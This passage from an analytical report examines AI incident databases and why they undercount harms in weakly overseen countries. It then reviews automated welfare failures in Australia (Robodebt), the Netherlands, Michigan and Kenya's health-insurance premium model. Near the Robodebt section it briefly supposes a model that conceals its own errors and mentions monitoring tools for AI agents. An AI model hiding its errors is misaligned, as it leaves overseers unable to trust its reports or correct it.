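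The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes reports from the public. Its scope is wider and includes disputes such as the one over Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator.

Software collects most of the records in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the events into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could.

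| | Who or what selects cases | Latest available total |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors | About 1,600 incidents (July 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Human editors | 905 incidents and controversies (May 2024) |
| OECD monitor | Language models | About 18,900 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |

The OECD total is a poor count of harms. On one day in November 2026, the new entries included a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The software also groups articles only within a four-day window, so one event can appear several times if newspapers return to it later. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged duplicates across all three databases and removed OECD entries that involved no actual harm. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD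 monitor alone.

Still, the number of recorded incidents is growing quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a 55% increase. The OECD monitor recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

A rising count of incidents does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the count depends on how often AI does harm per use, how much people use it, and how readily anyone reports the harm. They tried to separate these factors for American users who turned to chatbots for support about suicide or self-harm. Matching AIID records rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They estimate that, over the same period, conversations on the subject tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million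 to 4 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from about 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot.

### Where the recorded cases come from

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 905 cases in AIAAIC in May 2024. Three countries accounted for nearly 60% of them: the United States (46.9%), the United Kingdom (6.5%) and China (5.9%). The United States had 424 cases and India had 21, although India has more than four times as many people. Per person, the United States had over 80 times as many recorded cases as India.

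Heavier use of AI probably explains only a little of that difference. By Microsoft's estimates, working-age Americans are roughly twice as likely as working-age Indians to use generative AI. AIAAIC's country label may explain part of the rest, because it can refer to either where an incident originated or where it did most of its damage. A faulty American product may therefore count as an American case even if it harmed people elsewhere.

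The choice of news sources also affects which incidents are recorded. *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times* were the most common sources of AIID reports, and Agarwal and Nene found that the other leading sources were also American or European. The OECD monitor covers more languages, but it draws on what its methodology calls reputable international outlets, which may exclude district newspapers and local radio stations. The databases probably share many sources, so if two of them show few cases in the same country, that is hardly independent confirmation that few occurred there.

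### How a harm gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass. Take a family that a welfare model has wrongly refused:

1. **Detection:** somebody notices that the refusal was wrong.
2. **Attribution:** somebody recognises that the model caused it, and doesn't blame a clerk or a missing form.
3. **Recording:** somebody writes the case down and keeps the record.
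4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person willing to report it, such as a journalist or lawyer.
5. **Capture:** the database's editors or software pick up the report.
6. **Scope:** the case fits the database's definition of an incident.

Companies rarely help with disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' mandatory filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. AIID's editors have also asked companies to respond publicly to their incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found official responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since the editors began asking. Most disclosure therefore depends on victims, journalists, courts and researchers, who have more money and legal protection in some countries than in others.

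Small differences at each stage compound into a very large difference at the end. In a hypothetical example, two countries each suffer 100 harms. At each stage, 80% of the remaining harms pass in country C and 40% pass in country D. The example leaves out the scope stage because a database's definition is the same for both countries.

| Harms remaining after | Country C (80%) | Country D (40%) |
|---|---|---|
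| Detection | 80 | 40 |
| Attribution | 64 | 16 |
| Recording | 51 | 6.4 |
| Disclosure | 41 | 2.6 |
| Capture | 33 | 1.0 |

D is half as good as C at each stage, but it ends up with about one record, compared with 33 for C. D would have to suffer about 3,200 harms to produce as many records as C.

The same filter distorts the order in which harms appear. If both countries suffered one harm a month from the same starting date, the first harm in C to reach the database would, on average, be the third to happen there, in the third month. In D it would be about the 98th, in the ninth year. A researcher who sorted the database by date would conclude that C was harmed first, even if D's harms had started several years earlier.

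### What an empty record is worth

A low number of records from a country is still some evidence that it suffered few harms, but only weak evidence. Suppose a database has no cases from D. If harms reach the database independently of one another, this would happen about 90% of the time if D had suffered ten harms and 36% of the time if it had suffered 100. The empty record therefore raises the odds of ten harms rather than 100 by a factor of only 2.5.

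If 40% of harms passed each stage, 1,000 harms would leave about ten records, so an empty record would practically rule out that many. But nobody knows the real rate for any country. At 30%, 1,000 harms would leave between two and three records on average, and none about one time in eleven.

A small number of incident records is not evidence of many hidden harms either. Weak reporting could explain why thousands of AI victims in a country went unnoticed, but the lack of records would be even easier to explain if there were no victims. Evidence of hidden harm has to come from other sources, such as audits or interviews with people whom a system has turned away.

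The records also have gaps inside AI companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect detailed data on failures of their own systems, but outsiders cannot study reports that stay inside the company. California now requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the law does not require anyone to publish the reports. An AI company could therefore have a serious internal failure that appears in none of the three databases. These missing records weaken the evidence for both the weak-oversight and the heavy-use expectation.

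### Harms that go unseen

Incident databases are least likely to record slow, administrative harms spread over many poor people. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that assigns lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. Eticas did document failures in the childhood risk model it audited, but the report went unpublished for six years.

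Gradual harms are hard to see even in countries with many journalists. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. All its accounts come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from the children.

AIID's recent additions fit this pattern. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026 by theme, then did the same for the 148 added between May and July. Only 15 of the 257 incidents fell under policing, public services and other institutional decisions. Scams, political influence and sexual images accounted for 113 (44%), mostly through deliberate misuse rather than unreliable or misaligned AI. Atherton warns that the themes partly reflect what the editors chose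 to research.

Sudden deaths and public breakdowns are visible almost anywhere. When Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan and stranded passengers, the failure was obvious without an audit. In Zhuzhou, another Chinese city, the authorities suspended a robotaxi service after a vehicle hit two pedestrians. If weakly overseen countries were having many such accidents, the databases should contain a fair number of them. Finding no such accidents on record would be much better evidence that few occur than finding no welfare errors on record.

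But people can easily overlook AI's part in a visible disaster, such as a warning that never arrived. Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Although the earthquake was known worldwide, AIID's editors added the alert failure only in mid-2026.

### Searching for missing cases

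AIID's editors have started looking for cases that nobody submitted. While following reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press, then went back through older coverage. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton cautions that the cluster partly results from the search and does not measure how often such harms occur there.

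The gap in incident records is much larger for Africa. Between February 2020 and July 2026, African incidents made up about 1.3% of those in the OECD monitor and 4.2% of those in AIID, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). Most of the African incidents were deepfakes, scams and other information harms, which are easier to discover than a faulty decision inside a ministry.

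Africa has about 18% of the world's people. Even if Africans used AI at only half the world's average rate, they would account for about 9% of use. That is twice Africa's share of the incidents in AIID and seven times its share in the OECD monitor. Africa's share may be higher in AIID because AIID's editors scan African news and fact-checking sites, although the two databases also define incidents differently.

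Better news searches can't make up for failures at the earlier stages. In the invented example, a perfect search would raise country D's capture rate from 40% to 100%, but its records only from about one to between two and three. Raising all five rates to 60% would raise them to about eight. This supports Iradukunda's call for funding for African researchers, journalists and civil-society groups who can find harms as they occur, and for governments to set up national monitoring. One good investigation can bring a hidden failure through several stages at once, as journalists showed when they exposed a faulty government algorithm in Kenya.

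### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would divide the number of harms by the number of decisions AI systems made, and investigators would look for harms instead of waiting for reports. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. For a welfare model, the question might be how many households it wrongly refused in a year, out of all those it scored.

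To compare wrongful refusals in two countries, auditors could draw 1,000 refusals at random from each country's model, visit the households, and judge every case by the same standard. Multiplying each model's error rate by its total number of refusals would estimate all its wrongful refusals, including those of families who never complained. The auditors would also need to know when each model went into use, because error rates alone can't show which country suffered harm first.

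In the United States, companies must report self-driving car crashes to the regulator, and Waymo publishes the distance its cars have driven, so anyone can estimate its crashes per mile. There is no equivalent public data for the models used in welfare decisions. Where governments don't have to disclose their algorithms, outsiders can't even count the systems in use, let alone the decisions made with them.

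In the meantime, Mengesha and colleagues suggest working with poor data by comparing one year with the next. If a country's newspapers miss the same proportion of harms every year, the trend will still be right. This does not help to compare countries, because the proportion missed differs between them. They also recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, and national totals of AI harm in weakly overseen countries may well be that uncertain.

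For now, individual cases that courts, auditors or journalists have examined closely are more useful than national totals. These cases can show when a failure began, who noticed it and how long it took to stop, though not how common such failures are.

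## Why did automated welfare systems fail in rich countries?

Official inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands examined two of the best-known failures of automation in public services, and courts in Michigan dealt with a third. In each case, a government falsely accused at least tens of thousands of people of owing it money.

Australia's system applied a simple formula, Michigan's matched records by fixed rules, and the Dutch tax office used an older kind of risk model to choose whom to investigate. None of these systems resembled a modern chatbot or AI agent. The cases are still relevant to the question of where AI will first cause serious harm, because all three happened in rich democracies with active courts and newspapers.

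### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia pays unemployment benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid. Robodebt took a person's earnings from tax records, often for a whole year, and spread them evenly over the period, a method called income averaging. It then compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

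Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her $26,000 across the year as $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have left that amount undeclared each fortnight she was on benefits. If her benefit was $500 and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (invented figures), the system would calculate that she was overpaid $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all, even though she owes nothing.

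Averaging income is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Among people on benefits whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it was over $200 a fortnight above or below their average, according to Austaxpolicy, a tax policy website.

The government had matched tax and benefit records for years, but only to choose files for staff to check. Officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years with as little staff time as possible. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to obtain evidence, later described how Robodebt made people disprove the debt themselves online (overview reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). They sometimes needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's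 website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

Officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect the system to average the income of most of the others. Even people who replied and confirmed that their yearly total was correct could receive a debt, because the system then averaged that total. The system also added a 10% penalty automatically.

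### Five years of warnings

The first warning came in late 2014, before Robodebt began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. But a different department, Human Services, was designing the scheme. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a Human Services official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while the two departments prepared the proposal.

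In September 2016, Human Services went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, which was as many cases as staff had previously reviewed in a year. By December, newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging.

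The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services first supplied a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

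Meanwhile, people were challenging their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and winning. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney gave the first of five rulings that explained why Robodebt was unlawful. At least 424 tribunal decisions went against income averaging, according to a minister's interview published as the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Few people heard about them, because the tribunal's first-level decisions became public only if somebody appealed. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that Human Services didn't appeal Carney's rulings and kept averaging other people's income.

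The scheme ended only when a case reached a court whose ruling could embarrass the government. In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government accepted that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. Its senior legal adviser had reached a similar conclusion that September. In November, the government stopped raising debts from that data alone.

The delay caused most of the damage. By late January 2017, the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people. The final total was about 433,000, so roughly three quarters of the victims received their debts after the problem was in the newspapers. (The true share may be somewhat lower, because the earlier figure leaves out debts from the manual version that came before.)

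### What Robodebt's victims received

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the false debts at at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars, or about $4,070 a person. The government collected around $751 million of this from 381,000 people, sometimes by taking their tax refunds. Some people went without food, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some died by suicide as a result of the scheme.

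Victims began a class action in November 2019, and the government settled for $112 million, on top of refunding and cancelling the debts. Justice Murphy (2021) approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. He called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

The Royal Commission then reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It also uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These allowed the victims to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed, without admitting liability, to pay up to another $548.5 million, of which $475 million was for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

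Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. About 125,000 people have registered. Those who repaid a false debt can accept $1,750 without proving any further loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Close relatives can also claim if a false debt contributed to a death and the bereavement made them ill. The last payments are due by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

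SBS News puts the government's total cost at more than $2.4 billion. The false debts and the two settlements add up to about that much, so most of the cost is money the government was never owed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal lasted longer and depended less on automation. The Netherlands pays working parents an allowance towards childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports that between 2004 and 2019 the tax office stopped many parents' allowances and demanded back everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes.

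From 2013 the tax office used a model to score applications for their risk of error or fraud, and staff investigated those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so a foreign parent could face an investigation when a Dutch parent with identical paperwork did not. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

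Using nationality this way can do harm even if foreign and Dutch parents make mistakes at the same rate. If each group has 1,000 parents, 50 of whom have made an error, staff who check 10% of the Dutch parents and 50% of the foreign ones will find about five errors among the Dutch parents and 25 among the foreign ones. Foreign parents would be five times as likely to face a demand for money, and officials could easily take the results as proof that foreigners cheat more.

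These demands were ruinous because the tax office reclaimed the full benefit, however small the unproven payment. A parent who received €10,000 in a year but couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the childcare costs had to repay all €10,000. A proportionate rule might have reclaimed a few hundred euros. Judges accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, and the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, abandoned it only in October 2019.

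In December 2020, the Dutch House of Representatives published the findings of a parliamentary inquiry in *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). At the time, Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021) reported that around 10,000 families had been forced to repay tens of thousands of euros each. The government resigned in January 2021. By 2024, DutchNews.nl reported that tens of thousands of parents had been falsely accused and that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children from families affected by the scandal.

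Parliament then commissioned a second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"), to find out how this happened. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was “blind to the people”* (2024), the inquiry found, among other things, that digitisation and budget cuts left less help for people who struggled with forms, while tougher fraud laws led agencies to punish innocent mistakes.

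The government promised each affected family at least €30,000. Three years later, in February 2024, many were still waiting for effective compensation. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who were still trying to get their children back from foster care.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency was in financial trouble after the 2008 recession. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a $47 million system called MiDAS to determine, without human review, whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The agency fined those the system flagged. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, so the failing system could have looked successful to anyone who saw only the agency's accounts.

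MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state found 93% of the cases it had re-examined were wrong. That figure covers only the cases the state had checked, though it is often quoted as the error rate for all of them. By the time of a later settlement, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. At least 40% of the findings were therefore wrong.

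Part of the cause was a data import fault, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. The state auditor also found that the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they could miss the deadline to appeal.

Claimants sued in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2022, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people were accused, but only about 8,100 could claim a share, because the settlement covered only people whose money or property the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. Those eligible would get an average of about $2,500 each before legal fees. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the failure ended.

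### Do these cases refute the weak-oversight expectation?

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure began | July 2015 | 2004 (risk model from 2013) | October 2013 |
| Who exposed it | Recipients, tribunal members, charities, journalists | Parents, lawyers, journalists, members of parliament | Claimants and their lawyers, the state auditor |
| Failure stopped | November 2019 | 2019 | August 2015 |
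| Main remedy | Debts cancelled or refunded; settlements of $112 million and $548.5 million | At least €30,000 promised to each family | $20 million settlement for about 8,100 people |

These cases count against the expectation that AI failures will first cause serious harm in the countries with the weakest oversight. Australia, the Netherlands and the United States have strong courts and a free press, yet all three suffered serious harm from automated decisions years before chatbots became common. Their technical capacity helped to cause that harm. Robodebt needed tax and benefit records that a computer could match by the hundred thousand. Bangladesh would struggle to build such a scheme because its government databases are unconnected.

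One explanation is that the agencies were poorly checked. Australia had an Ombudsman with staff and legal powers, but officials withheld the facts from it. The tribunal knew the facts but could rule only on individual cases. In Michigan, nobody checked the accusations before the agency sent them. The people affected were mostly poor, and their situation fit Eubanks's description of "low rights environments".

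This reply is more convincing if the weak oversight was visible beforehand, because people can call any agency poorly checked once it has failed. In Australia, an auditor with access could have seen before the first mass mailing that Human Services had removed the officials who used to check each file and had not properly evaluated its pilot. Michigan's decision to let software make findings of fraud was just as visible.

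The Dutch case fits less well. Staff investigated the applications that the model selected, and parents could go to court, but judges backed the tax office. DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the inquiry blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges. The overseers had enough capacity but shared the tax office's harsh view of mistakes. An auditor might have objected to the use of nationality, but more staff and money for oversight would probably not have changed the recovery rule while the courts supported it.

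We can't tell from three famous scandals how often well-checked agencies fail, and the scandals are famous partly because their countries have inquiries and class actions. Comparing Australia before and after Robodebt gives better evidence. For years beforehand, the same department used the same kind of records with an official checking each case, and nothing went wrong on Robodebt's scale. But Robodebt also covered far more cases, including many that were less suspicious, so the comparison is imperfect.

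So the cases support the expectation that harm comes first where oversight is weakest when it is applied to institutions, but weaken it when it is applied to whole countries. National institutions still made a large difference afterwards. The Royal Commission's documents helped to win compensation more than four times as large as the first settlement. But relief was not quick even with strong institutions. We can only learn whether it is slower under weaker ones by comparing these cases with countries such as Kenya and India, where fewer bodies check automated services.

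Australia may not have closed the gap either. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the government consider establishing a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and a consistent legal framework for making them. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle. But in March 2026, after the anti-corruption findings came out, the MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law to govern automated decisions. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), she argued that progress in AI made it more urgent.

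### Which lessons apply to modern AI?

Robodebt's predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and an agency that buys a language model to handle claims will often hope to save money in the same way. Keeping staff out also removes the people most likely to notice a mistake. Making claimants disprove a decision is equally unfair whether a formula or a language model made it.

BTW Media argues, in an analysis of Robodebt, that recording warning signs is not a safety mechanism if nobody has the authority to suspend the system. The same applies to the tools now used to monitor AI agents.

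Modern AI's errors are harder to prove than Robodebt's. Anyone with old payslips and a calculator could show that Robodebt's income averaging had gone wrong, and a court could declare every debt based on it invalid in a few paragraphs. A language model that reads each file separately may make different mistakes in different cases, leaving no single rule for a court to strike down. But it could also detect from a payslip that a job had ended in December. It might therefore create fewer false debts than Robodebt did, but make each one harder to contest.

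These cases are also of little use for understanding misaligned AI. The systems had no aims of their own and hid nothing, and officials were responsible for the deception in Robodebt. None of the three governments faced the added problem of a model that concealed its own errors.

Ordinary testing could have caught Robodebt's central error before launch. Human Services could have run the formula on a few hundred old files in which staff had already established people's fortnightly earnings, then counted the false debts. An agency can test a language model in much the same way, but it would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

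## What happened when countries with fewer checks automated public services?

Kenya's government had its health insurance algorithm tested before launch. In September 2024 consultants warned that the algorithm would probably overcharge poor households. The government launched it days later anyway, and it has since set premiums for millions of people.

### How Kenya turns a roof and a radio into a premium

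The Social Health Authority (SHA) took over Kenya's public health insurance in October 2024. Informal workers, who have no payslip, make up more than 80% of the workforce. Under the old scheme, they could choose to join for a flat 500 shillings a month, a little under $4. Now everybody must register and pay according to income. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) explains that employers deduct 2.75% from salaries, while other households pay 2.75% of SHA's estimate of their income. The minimum is 300 shillings a month.

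SHA estimates incomes with a proxy means test, a model that predicts what a household earns from visible facts such as its roof, toilet or radio. World Bank economists helped to develop the method in the 1990s for countries where few people have tax records. Kenya's version uses 43 facts, and its designers set the weight of each one by linear regression, a simple form of machine learning. They used a 2021 survey that had recorded both these facts and the actual spending of about 17,000 households. (Surveys of this kind measure spending because people report it more reliably than income.) One formula covers towns and another the countryside, but both have the same form:

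**log(estimated spending per person) = starting value + weight₁ × answer₁ + … + weight₄₃ × answer₄₃**

Each answer becomes a number, such as 1 for owning a radio and 0 for not owning one. Undoing the logarithm and scaling up from one person to the whole household gives the estimated income. Then:

**monthly premium = 2.75% × estimated household income, or 300 shillings if that is more**

Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) follows an imaginary couple, Kamau and Wanjiku, who have two children, grow maize in rural Murang'a County and earn 11,000 shillings a month. From their answers to a set of questions, none of which covers this year's poor harvest, a formula estimates their income at 18,500 shillings. Owning their home raises the estimate by 3,287 shillings, a phone by 2,970 and electricity by 2,139, while their iron roof lowers it by 1,710.

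At 2.75%, the couple should pay about 303 shillings a month, but SHA would charge them about 509, or 4.6% of their actual income. They would overpay by nearly 2,500 shillings a year.

### Rebuilding the formula

The government had published the general formula in March 2024 without listing its variables. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan investigative newsroom, asked SHA for the details under the country's access-to-information law. SHA did not reply until the Ombudsman ordered it to. In November it disclosed the 43 variables and the survey, but not the weights.

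Africa Uncensored worked with Lighthouse Reports, another investigative newsroom, and *The Guardian*. The journalists obtained the survey data and recalculated the weights using 80% of the households. They then ran the model on the other 20% and compared its estimates with what those households had spent. Academics at three universities reviewed the reconstruction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

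Among the poorest households, the model overestimated spending in 80% of cases and got it right in 16%. It underestimated spending for more than 60% of the richest households. It also placed 39% of households in the poorest two fifths above that group, and more than half of those in the poorest quarter above that quarter. Some of these households were probably just below the cut-off, where a small error is enough to misclassify them.

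Other errors were large. One elderly farmer and his wife in the survey relied on rainwater and sometimes skipped meals. The model overestimated their income partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio, and because he had once completed a year of vocational school. Under the model, they would have paid more than two and a half times the correct premium.

SHA's real model may differ from the reconstruction, because officials may have cleaned the data or adjusted the results without disclosing it. The journalists also tested their model on survey answers, whereas families registering with SHA fill in a form themselves and may answer differently. But Lighthouse Reports points out that the method is known to overcharge the poorest, so the overcharging is unlikely to come only from mistakes in the reconstruction.

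### Why the errors fall on the poorest

If two rural families have the same roof, toilet and radio, the formula gives them the same estimate, close to the average for households like theirs, even if one has just lost most of its income. The estimate is too high for that family. The formula also overestimates how well off many families in the poorest group of any survey are, because they are worse off than their homes suggest, and it underestimates many in the richest group for the opposite reason.

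The size of the error depends on R², the share of the variation between households that the model explains. The journalists' model had an R² of 0.46 in the countryside and 0.66 in towns. If these figures refer to the logarithm of spending, which is what the model predicts, a standard result for linear regression gives the average estimate:

**estimate ÷ typical spending = (real spending ÷ typical spending)^R²**

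| Real spending, compared with a typical household | Average estimate, countryside | Average estimate, towns |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Half | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Double | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Four times | 1.89 | 2.50 |

On average, then, the formula makes a rural household that spends a quarter of the typical amount look about twice as well off as it is, and one that spends four times the typical amount look less than half as well off as it is. Asking more informative questions would reduce these errors, but no formula of this kind can remove them unless it predicts spending perfectly.

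The model was also more likely to place poor households above the poverty line if they had electricity, which is usually associated with higher income. A family that gets connected to the grid could therefore see its premium rise even though it earns no more than before.

Designers can still choose who bears more of the error. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the tool's early design for a consultancy, told the journalists that lower estimates would protect the poor but let more rich households underpay. In their account, which also appeared in The Elephant, he said the government chose to classify the rich correctly because a rich person who paid too little would never admit it, while a poor person who paid too much could appeal.

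That argument depends on a working appeal process. Kenyans.co.ke reported that the health minister at the time said people could contest a premium and somebody would come to check their answers. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay while pregnant, used the automated appeal line and was refused without a reason. One case cannot show how often appeals succeed, but the system makes the people with the least time and money responsible for getting errors corrected, much as Robodebt did.

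### What the government knew

Consultants from IDinsight, a firm that SHA had hired, tested the model before launch and called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey behind it included few very poor households and predated several economic shocks. The consultants wrote that without new data, the system was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people should pay.

IDinsight suggested changes, including first sorting households into broad income groups. It expected these to improve predictions for low-income households by only 7% and did not guarantee better results overall. When the journalists tested the changes on the survey data, the share of low-income households placed in the correct band fell from 54% to 47%. It is unclear whether SHA ever adopted the changes, but in November 2025 it told the journalists it was still using the original formula.

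Other reports of warnings rely on unnamed sources. One source said that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had cautioned that the model would handle irregular incomes poorly. An engineer recalled that when officials saw how much money the system would raise, they asked whether it could raise more.

Kenya's government had hired people with the expertise to find the flaw, and they found it, but nobody who understood it had the power to delay the launch. Australia had the same problem in 2014, when government lawyers doubted that income averaging was legal.

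### SHA's defence

SHA replied two days after the investigation came out. Its main evidence was that 92% of informal households have premiums of 850 shillings a month or less, according to Nyambura (2026) in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*. Of all assessed households, 45% pay between 300 and 500 shillings, 47% between 501 and 850, and 0.4% more than 3,500. SHA also called proxy means testing "a globally recognised best practice" and pointed to its use in Colombia and Indonesia, according to Radio Generation's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*.

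The 92% figure shows that most premiums are small, but not whether they are correct. It would include Kamau and Wanjiku's 509 shillings, as well as the 650 shillings usually charged to people whom Grace, a health volunteer, helps to register in a poor part of Nairobi. SHA would charge 650 shillings to a household with an income of about 23,600, but Grace's clients below the poverty line may have to spend 10% or more of their income on the premium. By SHA's own figures, over half of informal households now owe more than the old flat rate of 500 shillings, which was also voluntary. SHA could answer the criticism much better by measuring the real incomes of a random sample of registered households.

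One study, *Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025), reported better results. It found that a model for identifying the poorest 40% would miss 25.9% of them, compared with 39% in the journalists' test. For the poorest 25%, it put the exclusion error at only 2.7%, though it may have defined that error differently. But Ng'ang'a and Khaoya withdrew the paper in May 2026, the month of the investigation, so its figures are weak evidence.

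The comparison with other countries is a little more favourable to SHA. An Australian government study of four countries found that proxy means tests missed between 44% and 71% of poor households, so Kenya's model is ordinary by that standard. But most countries use these tests to hand out aid, so a poor family wrongly classed as better off misses out on aid, while in Kenya it gets a larger bill.

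Leaving the choice to people has its own problems. In an earlier Kenyan programme, from 2020, volunteers and village elders helped to pick poor households for free insurance. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?* found that local politicians influenced the lists, sometimes to reward supporters, and that only 48% of the 882,291 enrolled households completed the required biometric registration. It recommends a standard electronic test combined with community checks. But *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (Maritim, Mbau and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of those involved remain wary of the test, fearing it would exclude poor people, invite manipulation and miss what local people mean by poverty.

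### How much harm has it done?

SHA had 12.6 million informal members in March 2026, not counting dependants. If each represented one household and their incomes were spread like those in the survey, the audit's error rate would mean that SHA had placed nearly two million poor households too high (12.6 million × 40% × 39%). This estimate is rough because some members may share a household and informal workers are probably poorer than average.

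Families who cannot pay an excessive premium can be denied care. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living in Nairobi, badly broke her leg and learned at the hospital that she owed 7,800 shillings for a year's cover, which would have cost 3,600 at the minimum rate. Her friends raised less than half of what she owed, and the hospital sent her home. She had the operation a week later but has not been able to afford further payments or aftercare. Having to pay for the whole year at once also made the cover harder to afford, and even a perfect income estimate would not have changed that requirement.

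Grace told the journalists that people were dying at home because they could not pay. Her account is a reason to investigate, but it can't show how many people died or how many of them could have paid a correct premium.

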